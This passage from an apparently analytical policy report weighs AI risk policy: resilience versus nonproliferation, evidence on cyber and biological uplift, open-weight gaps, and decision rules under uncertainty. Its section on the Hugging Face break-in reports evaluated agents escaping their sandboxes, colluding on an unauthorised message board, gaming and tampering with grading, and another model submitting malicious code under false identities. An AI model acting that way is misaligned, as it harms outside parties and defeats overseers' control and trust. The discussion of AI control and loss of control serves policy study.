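Governments can build resilience and impose restrictions at the same time. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security on the offence-defence balance, recommended more spending on cybersecurity and on AI research that favours defenders. It also recommended enforcing export controls, improving security at AI companies and clarifying their liability. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

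### Can the same approach work for biology?

Since a biological attacker needs more than knowledge, Kapoor and Narayanan would strengthen the checks on the other steps, such as getting materials and equipment:

- Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully for dangerous sequences.
- Authorities would track who has access to dangerous materials.
- Experts would use AI to judge the risks of newly designed compounds.
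- Trusted specialists would try to make something dangerous with AI's help and report which checks failed to stop them.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already online. This argument is convincing if models mostly repeat what people can look up, but less so if a model can coach someone through failed laboratory work, since practical skill is one of the barriers the argument relies on.

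Recovering from a biological attack is also much harder than recovering from a cyberattack. Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, compare the human body to computer code because both have vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit. Viruses exploit the body's vulnerabilities by accident, and Smith and Naam fear that people with AI will do so on purpose. Developers can fix software by sending out an update, but to protect people from a new disease, scientists would have to develop a vaccine or treatment, manufacturers would have to produce it and health workers would have to reach millions of people while the disease spread.

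The biological programme therefore depends mostly on prevention. Like limits on AI models, it also depends on controlling access, and an attacker can use any supplier that fails to screen its orders. Kapoor and Narayanan make two good points in reply: a batch of DNA is a physical object, which is easier to control than a file that people can copy without limit, and an attacker has to get past several checks instead of one. Governments should strengthen these checks whatever they think about AI. It's less clear that the checks would be enough, because a single failure could do so much harm. A government therefore has a stronger reason to delay a model that gives real help with pathogens than one that finds software flaws, which defenders can also use to repair their own systems.

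### Why they call nonproliferation brittle

Nonproliferation means reducing risk by limiting who has a dangerous capability. For AI, this could include export controls, licences to build or release models, and a ban on open-weight models. Kapoor and Narayanan object that all of these measures rely on a single protection, control over access to the model. If a thief steals the weights, a safeguard fails or a hostile government trains its own model, attackers can get past that control and target hospitals and power grids that may have done little to prepare.

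They also expect enforcement to become more intrusive. AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, and many organisations have published their code, data and training methods. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule. As training gets cheaper, officials would also have to monitor ever smaller data centres, a problem Barnett describes. To keep capabilities scarce, they would eventually have to restrict open-weight models and even the paid online services through which businesses use closed models.

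Finally, the policy could fail all at once if one discovery made training much cheaper and put the capability within reach of many people. The damage would be greater if governments had relied on scarcity and neglected defence.

This is a strong argument against relying on nonproliferation alone, but a weaker one against a temporary restriction that comes with investment in defence. A three-month delay could do a lot of good, but only if hospitals use it to repair their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor offer little evidence for their claim that nonproliferation draws attention away from defence, though this may well be true of busy legislators.

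People can support strengthening defence even if they don't think AI is a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects that premise but concludes that the policy recommendations may still be correct. It argues that slowing down defenders while adversaries speed up is especially dangerous when the technology is abnormal.

### Thierer's more market-minded version

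Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He calls his default position "permissionless innovation". R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* sums it up as the view that people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with particular abuses.

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, argued that precautionary rules have drawbacks that people rarely notice, such as fewer new products, higher prices and less learning through trial and error. He thought bans and pauses were futile because many countries would never give up capabilities that their adversaries were developing. He also argued that restrictions might create dangers by depriving society of inventions that could reduce other risks. He made exceptions, such as for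 pervasive police use of facial recognition, but in most cases he preferred "soft law", informal rules and standards that companies, professional bodies and governments work out together.

Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, gave a House subcommittee a more detailed plan. States can already use consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws against people who cause harm with AI. More than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, and Thierer wanted Congress to override state rules on frontier models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would oversee the safety of those models. Congress could give them more money and authority, and might add light transparency requirements or tailored liability rules.

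After Mythos, the Washington Examiner published a similar argument for voluntary NIST guidelines and CAISI testing instead of licensing. Pethokoukis likewise wrote that Mythos had changed the political debate but not "the right answer".

*Radical Optionality* places Thierer's position under the heading "Let the Market Handle It", which is a little unfair, since he wants the state to enforce a good deal of law. But he differs from Kapoor and Narayanan about what the state should do before anyone breaks that law. If criminals threaten a rural hospital, Thierer would offer the hospital standards it can follow and punish the attackers afterwards. Kapoor and Narayanan would also have the state pay to test and repair the hospital's systems in advance. Their plan fits the problem better, because a standard doesn't give a poor hospital the money to protect itself, and foreign hackers may never face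 a court.

They also disagree about who should regulate. Thierer wants one national framework for frontier models, while Narayanan and Kapoor favour several regulators, even competing ones, so that one agency's mistake doesn't affect everything. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't share Thierer's general suspicion of new rules. They cite an American law from 2000 that helped online commerce grow by making electronic signatures valid.

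Voluntary standards work only if companies follow them. Bill Gates called the idea that the AI industry can regulate itself "insane", according to The Ezra Klein Show's *Bill Gates’s Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan now concede they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. Their admission is a bigger problem for Thierer's plan than for theirs, because his relies more on voluntary good behaviour.

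### A programme that needs a capable government

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the United States is bad at the kind of policymaking they recommend. Congress would have to pass laws and provide money, agencies would have to work together, and warnings would have to reach thousands of local organisations. Decades of added procedures and chances to block decisions have made this difficult. An executive order against a few AI companies is much easier, and they understand why people find it "morally satisfying" to put the burden on the businesses that create the risk. In May 2026 they could not point to any concrete federal action, even on matters both sides agreed on, such as transparency and legal protection for safety researchers.

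Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, found the same weakness in the government's handling of frontier models. Officials could not reliably measure how dangerous a model was, had not settled how to respond to a dangerous one, and had no institution to do either. This is a problem for both sides, because officials who can't measure a model's risks will also make poor decisions about which models to block.

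Resilience is harder to staff than nonproliferation, because it needs competent people in thousands of places, while a small, skilled office could review a handful of frontier models. But a resilience programme is useful even if it is only half finished, because each hospital that repairs its systems is safer whatever the others do. If a nonproliferation regime covers only some models, attackers may simply switch to the others.

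Kapoor and Narayanan reply that better ordinary government would also help with every later technology. They warn that if officials don't invest in resilience now, they may later have to adopt more onerous and less effective measures. This is a good reason to start investing, but the investment won't protect a school district next year. Until it takes effect, a narrow restriction with an end date may be the more realistic protection, and their argument doesn't rule that out.

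### Does the programme answer loss of control?

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI capabilities would probably keep increasing indefinitely. They proposed to stop capable systems from gaining power, rather than trying to guarantee that powerful systems would have good aims. For example, they would give an AI system access only to what its task requires and use an automatic cut-off to stop it when it crosses a safety limit. They treated deception by AI as an engineering problem and expected better AI to help detect it. Stronger computer security would be a second barrier, since a system that escaped control would face the same defences as a human hacker.

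The Hugging Face attack exposed a weakness in this account. During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet and broke into the platform to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Because this happened during testing, it did not depend on a cautious customer deciding to adopt the agents. In their September essay, Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation.

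They responded by putting more weight on AI control, which means keeping agents within limits even when they misbehave. They say known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but more capable agents will need better ones. They call for investment in new research, in turning existing research into usable tools, and in changing companies so that staff use those tools. They also want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. In their view, extra money will probably achieve more in control than in alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

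Kapoor and Narayanan also see the incidents as partial support for their expectation of gradual change. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, draws the opposite lesson in *'Warning shots' for AI*. It thinks loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, and that nobody can count on later incidents being as harmless.

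Even good control methods need people who can use them in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two exercises it ran in 2025, in which participants had to respond to a fast-moving loss of control at an AI company. Monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint that companies neglect control, but it means their cautious optimism depends on investment that has yet to happen.

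In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Many people who fear loss of control expect such a discontinuity. The framework offers them a reasonable plan for agents that people can still monitor and stop, but little for a system that people can no longer control.

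Kapoor and Narayanan have also come to ask more of AI companies. In May, they recommended resilience partly because it imposes no costs on those companies. By September, they wanted liability for AI agents' actions and standards for how AI companies govern themselves, and described those standards as a key way to "pace the frontier".

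## What do tests and incidents show about the risks?

By late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about cyberattacks but much less about biological weapons. The main evidence about loss of control came from incidents that happened while AI companies and outside evaluators were testing models.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on real software in the weeks before it announced the model on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It could also write working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system. One flaw it found had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The search that found it took a thousand runs and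 cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to write an exploit overnight and had a working one the next morning.

Given flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, did so twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview to do this, but the ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. This is good evidence that models develop dangerous abilities their developers did not plan.

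Anthropic's testing is weaker evidence about how much damage the model could do, because Anthropic chose the targets and outsiders could not check most of the findings. More than 99 percent of the flaws were unrepaired, and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published digital fingerprints of some findings, so that readers can later confirm it had them in April.

The UK government's AI Security Institute provided an outside check. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps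 on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview at first failed a second simulation, centred on industrial equipment, but by late May it had solved it too. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI had twice raised its estimate of how fast these abilities were growing, from doubling every eight months to every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster estimate, and AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

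The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them, they lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network. Many schools and small hospitals probably have such systems, so the test supports the view that the danger is real. It also supports ordinary precautions, since AISI advised organisations to install updates promptly, control who has access and keep good logs.

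### Defenders get the model first

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to repair their systems before other developers released similar models. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before.

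Mozilla has had well-documented success using AI to find flaws in Firefox. It fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) partly credits the company's staff, who had become much better at steering the models and filtering out useless reports.

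Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, have had more trouble. By the same date in May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to these projects, and their maintainers had repaired 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said the usual 90-day period for repairs was still in its early days and that it expected many more fixes soon.

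Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's Glasswing programme since April. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by November, with only 217 marked as fixed. In the eight weeks before 2 November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The quality of the reports was also in doubt. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports because the problems described were not security flaws.

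The count of fixes is certainly too low. Garrity found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The ledger also appears to leave out Glasswing partners' repairs to their own products. In October, Anthropic said that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) traces that figure to a survey of only some partners. The figure counts verified flaws, not repairs, and outsiders cannot check the partners' numbers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details.

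Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic accepts that many public models find them in large numbers, and claims that Mythos is ahead mainly at finding the most sophisticated flaws and at exploiting them. AISI's simulations give some support to the claim about exploitation.

Glasswing shows that a company can give defenders a head start without a government order, which helps the case for ordinary policy. It also bears out Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that repairs may be the hardest part, at least for open-source projects.

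### Have attackers gained as well?

Garrity thinks the danger has been exaggerated, because attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. That is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic had made public less than a fifth of the findings in its ledger, and attackers may not have known about the rest. The number also excludes flaws that criminals find themselves with AI.

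One of the two flaws was in Rejetto HFS, a file-sharing program. *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (Paganini, 2026) reported that researchers found the flaw with AI's help and that attackers were exploiting it by early October. A discovery meant to help defenders can also help attackers when users are slow to update.

The delay between a patch's release and its installation has become more dangerous. A patch gives attackers clues about the flaw it fixes, but working out the flaw from those clues used to take scarce expertise. When Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model 18 recent security patches for Firefox, it produced eight working exploits by itself. Given 21 patches for the core of Windows, it produced eight more that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

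Open-weight models can now do some of this too. In October, researchers at Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. This is some of the best evidence that attackers stand to gain, though it comes from research, not a crime.

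There is less evidence about actual criminals. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could jailbreak the earlier GLM-5.2. Those hackers may not have used the model successfully.

Companies that keep their weights private have more options, such as varying safeguards by customer. Since October, Anthropic has sorted approved security professionals into three levels of access. In a test described by The Hacker News, the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 hacking tasks for ordinary customers and 46 for people approved for defensive work. They blocked none for people approved to carry out authorised test attacks, and the model completed 34 of the tasks for them, as many as it did without safeguards. The company can thus help lawful testers while blocking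 similar requests from strangers, as long as it checks identities well and nobody steals the weights.

Carlini and colleagues think attackers could have the advantage at first, but expect defenders to benefit more from AI in the long run, as they did from fuzzers. The results so far are consistent with that forecast but don't confirm it. Well-staffed software companies have fixed many flaws, while small organisations and volunteer projects are more exposed to attack than they were a year ago.

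### How much does AI help with biological weapons?

AI models now do very well on written biology tests. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. The harder question is whether a model gives people "uplift", meaning the ability to do something dangerous that they could not do with an internet connection alone.

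Early studies found no clear evidence that language models help people plan biological attacks. The RAND Corporation assigned 15 teams to plan one, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) points out that RAND tested models from the summer of 2023. A small study of GPT-4 had a similar result.

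The most demanding test so far took place in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. They gave about half of the participants, chosen at random, access to the leading AI models, while the rest had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the central set of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent).

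This is the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a lack of practical skill holds novices back more than a lack of information does. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Active Site, which ran it, reported that the AI group tended to do better on most of the smaller measures, though the trend was not statistically significant. The evidence is also limited by the age of the models, which were more than a year old by late 2026.

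AI helps much more with work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, describes a study in which novices with AI answered questions from eight sets of biosecurity tasks about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet. The laboratory trial tested practical work and this study did not, so their results are compatible. Together they suggest that AI removes some obstacles to a biological attack but not others.

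Novices may also be the wrong people to study. According to the *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* review, people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask precise questions and notice mistakes in the answers. Junior researchers have already carried out successful gene-editing experiments that an AI system planned. The review also reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at evading the screening of DNA orders. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on that screening as one of their main protections, so this finding is a reason to improve it soon rather than treat it as sufficient.

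In a narrower trial in November 2026, the developers of a model called Beam tested how much it adds to what people can already download. They had novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, some with Beam and some with the open-weight Kimi K3. The study involved no laboratory work, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that it was small, covered a single pathogen and did not reach statistical significance. The comparison is useful for deciding whether to release one more model, but the total risk could keep rising even if each new model adds only a little.

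### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, each in its own isolated computing environment. Some of them got out and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, to investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings. It was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

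About 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents were apparently trying to get a better score. In July, The Decoder reported, based on OpenAI's first account, that they had broken in to steal the answers. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had worked out how to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and even tried to tamper with its records.

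AI agents attacked Hugging Face without any person ordering them to, and the company had to defend itself. California later sued OpenAI over the attack. But the agents did not cause a catastrophe, and the investigators did not find that they were pursuing power or trying to survive.

The incident is the strongest evidence so far for several claims by people who fear loss of control. Agents cooperated on a large scale against their developer's wishes and harmed an outside company. The harm occurred during a test, when a rule about releasing models would not have applied. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

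If known methods would have stopped the break-in, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, the incident shows carelessness as much as dangerous ability, and ordinary safety rules with real penalties might prevent the next one. Both readings are reasonable. They differ over whether companies can improve their controls faster than agents become more capable, and one incident isn't enough to tell.

The investigation was also limited because the investigators had only six days to study more than a thousand agents, and OpenAI decided what they could see and publish. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they marked. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

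Other companies have had similar problems. During an AISI evaluation, also in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented false identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic called this behaviour severe. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants companies to record them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Until companies do this, nobody can say how often agents misbehave or whether the rate is rising.

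### How far behind are open-weight models?

The delay gained from an order against a single American company depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Researchers estimate this gap by finding when a closed model first performed as well as a new open-weight model.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as a closed model from February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model from November 2025. CAISI, the American testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to the February model's.

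| Evaluator | What it measured | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | The best since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

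These estimates agree quite well, but they don't show a clear trend. AISI thought the gap in hacking had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025, while Epoch AI's average gap in general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four in early 2026. Small differences in method could easily explain changes of this size.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as catching up. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack, in April. In tests by NIST (2026), Kimi K3 finished it less than four months later, but only once in ten attempts, while the best publicly released closed models finished it six or seven times. Aspen Digital notes that British and American testers judged Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models. A low success rate may not matter to an attacker who can try repeatedly, but it probably would to one who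 must avoid detection.

Open models are often much cheaper as well, so attackers can afford more attempts. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5 and would have paid 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released five months later. That is more than 40 times cheaper, but the saving varies widely. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 where Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. AISI used advertised prices and did not compare costs on tasks that the cheaper models sometimes failed. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within about a year.

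Both sides use the gap in their arguments. Kapoor and Narayanan take it as evidence that restrictions on American companies soon stop working. AISI calls it preparation time, when people with access to the best closed models can repair their systems. On current figures, an order against a single closed model gives defenders roughly four to seven months. That time is useful if they make repairs, but seven months into Glasswing, Garrity counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger.

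Policy could change the gap. Open-weight developers learn partly from closed models' outputs, so withholding a closed model might slow them down, as might tighter controls on chips. They may also become more cautious. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while approved security partners examined the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The gap limits only measures that don't apply to open-weight developers, and an enforced international limit on training, such as Barnett's, would apply to them.

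### What nobody has measured

The broadest attempt to establish what experts agree on is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out on 3 February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it and more than 100 experts took part, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The report describes what general-purpose AI can do, which risks are emerging and how well people can manage them. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy notes, so the experts could endorse the same account of the evidence while disagreeing about what governments should do. The report came out before Mythos Preview, the Hugging Face attack and the results of the laboratory trial.

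Researchers could still fill several gaps in the evidence. There is no reliable count of how many criminal attacks involve AI, or estimate of how much damage AI adds. AISI plans to test models against networks with active defenders, which would show whether the models threaten well-protected organisations. Laboratory trials could include trained biologists and newer models, but such trials are slow and would raise their own safety problems.

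The chance of a catastrophe is much harder to measure. For a biological attack, researchers would need to know how many people would try, how many of those people AI would help past each obstacle, how often the remaining checks would fail and how far the disease would spread. The uplift studies address only part of the second question. For loss of control, researchers haven't agreed on which steps to measure. The Hugging Face agents broke rules to improve a score, which is weak evidence about whether a much more capable system would resist being shut down.

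An increase in risk is harder to detect when the probabilities are small. If AI raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack tenfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, most years would still pass without an attack. Neither a trial with 153 people nor a few attack-free years would reveal the increase.

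## How should a government decide when it cannot estimate the risk?

Nobody can yet say how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, but governments still have to choose a policy, and leaving the industry alone is one option. People who study such decisions defend three rules. Under cost-benefit analysis, officials make the best estimates they can and pick the policy with the best expected result. Under the precautionary principle, they guard against serious harm before anyone has proved it. Under a rule of preserving options, they avoid steps that are hard to reverse and prepare for later action.

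### Cost-benefit analysis

In cost-benefit analysis, officials multiply the size of a possible harm by its probability and compare the result with the cost of preventing it. A 10 percent chance of losing $100 billion counts as a loss of $10 billion, so a rule that removed the danger would be worth up to that much.

The method seems to need a probability, and for AI there may not be one. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war as an example of uncertainty and wrote, ‘We simply do not know’. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein suggests that the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years may be another example.

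The best-developed answer comes from Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI. Officials can't avoid deciding whether to regulate AI, just as a pedestrian can't avoid deciding whether to cross a road, and either choice implies a rough judgement of the odds. Leaving AI alone implies that regulation would do more harm than good. Phillips-Robins wants officials to state the numbers behind their judgement and improve them over time. When those numbers combine a tiny probability with an enormous loss, officials should also be able to defend the policy in words.

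In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object that the probability is only one of the unknowns. Officials may not know whether a policy would raise or lower the risk, and they have no agreed way to measure the harm of restricting people's freedom.

Officials can partly address this problem with break-even analysis, which Sunstein recommends when they know the range of outcomes but not the odds. If a technology would do $500 million of damage and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban is a mistake because even the smallest benefit exceeds the damage. The ranges for AI are too wide for such an easy answer, but officials can still work out how likely the danger would have to be to justify a restriction, and then ask whether that likelihood is plausible.

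### Weak and strong precaution

Under the weak forms of the precautionary principle, a lack of proof is no excuse for doing nothing, but officials can still weigh the costs of acting early. The European Union's version includes a cost-benefit comparison, according to *Radical Optionality*.

Strong forms of the precautionary principle reverse the burden of proof. Under the Wingspread Statement of 1998, which Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* applies to AI, the burden falls on those who propose a potentially harmful activity rather than on the public. An AI company would have to show that a new model was safe before building it.

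Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, argued that nobody can apply a strong precautionary principle consistently, because every option carries risks. A ban on a new medicine protects people from side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease, so the principle would forbid both the medicine and the ban. Phillips-Robins makes the same point about AI, which might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity, and adds that a principle of avoiding the worst case doesn't determine which precautions officials should take or how much they should spend.

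Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons for taking precautions against catastrophes. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters, even when it is unlikely. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Finally, sometimes nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is.

In that last situation, a government might use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One gamble brings either $100 or a bullet, and another brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds would sensibly take the second gamble, because its best outcome is only $50 lower and it carries no risk of being shot.

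Sunstein accepts maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, when one option's worst case is far worse than the alternative and little is lost by avoiding it. He rejects it as a general rule because a country that paid to remove every conceivable catastrophe might have no money left to prevent harms that are almost certain. He also thinks that removing the worst case for AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Even so, he finds strong protective measures reasonable when the odds of a genuine catastrophe are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. This is a good argument for inexpensive protections such as screening DNA orders. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence also need to show that the gains are smaller than Sunstein supposes, or that waiting is too dangerous.

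### Preserving options

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments are bad at predicting technology and slow to abandon outdated rules. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, for example, and personal computers soon made most of the law obsolete. Winter and Bullock would avoid heavy restrictions for now and spend freely on the government's ability to act later. They say a measure would be worth funding even if it had a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing, because it could improve the most important invention in history. They present this as an alternative to precaution, but it is also an expected-value argument that depends on very large stakes.

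The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) worked out a mathematical version of the rule in *Technology Speed Limits*. People learn about a technology by expanding its use, which may be irreversible, and by letting time pass, which delays the benefits. A company that captures the gains and escapes some of the harm will expand too fast. They propose a cap on how far the technology may grow in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. If the company goes slower than the cap because of something it has learned privately, society is no worse off. They proved that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company knows, and that it is the only policy with that guarantee that a government would still want to follow later.

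The regulator in this model still starts with an estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful and deals with a single company that has no foreign rival. The result therefore supports adjusting limits gradually more strongly than it supports any particular limit on AI.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows where the disagreements lie. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, L the loss if it is, e the share of that loss a restriction would prevent, and C the cost of the restriction. A government that never restricts AI can expect to lose pL. A government that restricts it now pays C and can still expect to lose p(1 − e)L, the part that the restriction fails to prevent. Restricting is better than never restricting when

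p > C/(eL).

Suppose the restriction costs 2 percent of a year's national income and the catastrophe would cost 100 percent. If the restriction would prevent half the loss, it is worth its cost when the chance of catastrophe is above 4 percent. If it would prevent only a tenth, the threshold rises to 20 percent. Two officials who both put the chance at 10 percent would therefore disagree about the restriction if one expected it to prevent half the loss and the other expected a tenth.

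A government can also wait. Suppose evidence will eventually settle whether the danger is real, and let h be the chance that a real danger strikes first. If there is no danger, waiting costs nothing. If a real danger strikes first, society loses all of L. If the evidence comes first, the government restricts AI then, with the same cost and the same effect as today. Waiting is better than restricting now when

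C(1 − p + ph) > pheL.

The left side is the expected saving from waiting, since a government that waits may never need to impose the restriction. The right side is the expected extra loss from facing the danger without the restriction in place. With p = 0.1 and e = 0.5, setting h to 0.1 gives 1.82 on the left and 0.5 on the right, so the government should wait. Raising h to 0.5 gives 1.9 and 2.5, so it should act now. The decision switches from waiting to acting when h reaches 0.375.

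The table gives the total expected cost of each policy, with a 10 percent chance of danger throughout.

| Share of loss prevented (e) | Chance the danger strikes first (h) | Never restrict | Restrict now | Wait for evidence | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 5.7 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 7.6 | Restrict now |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 11 | 9.3 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 9.6 | Wait |

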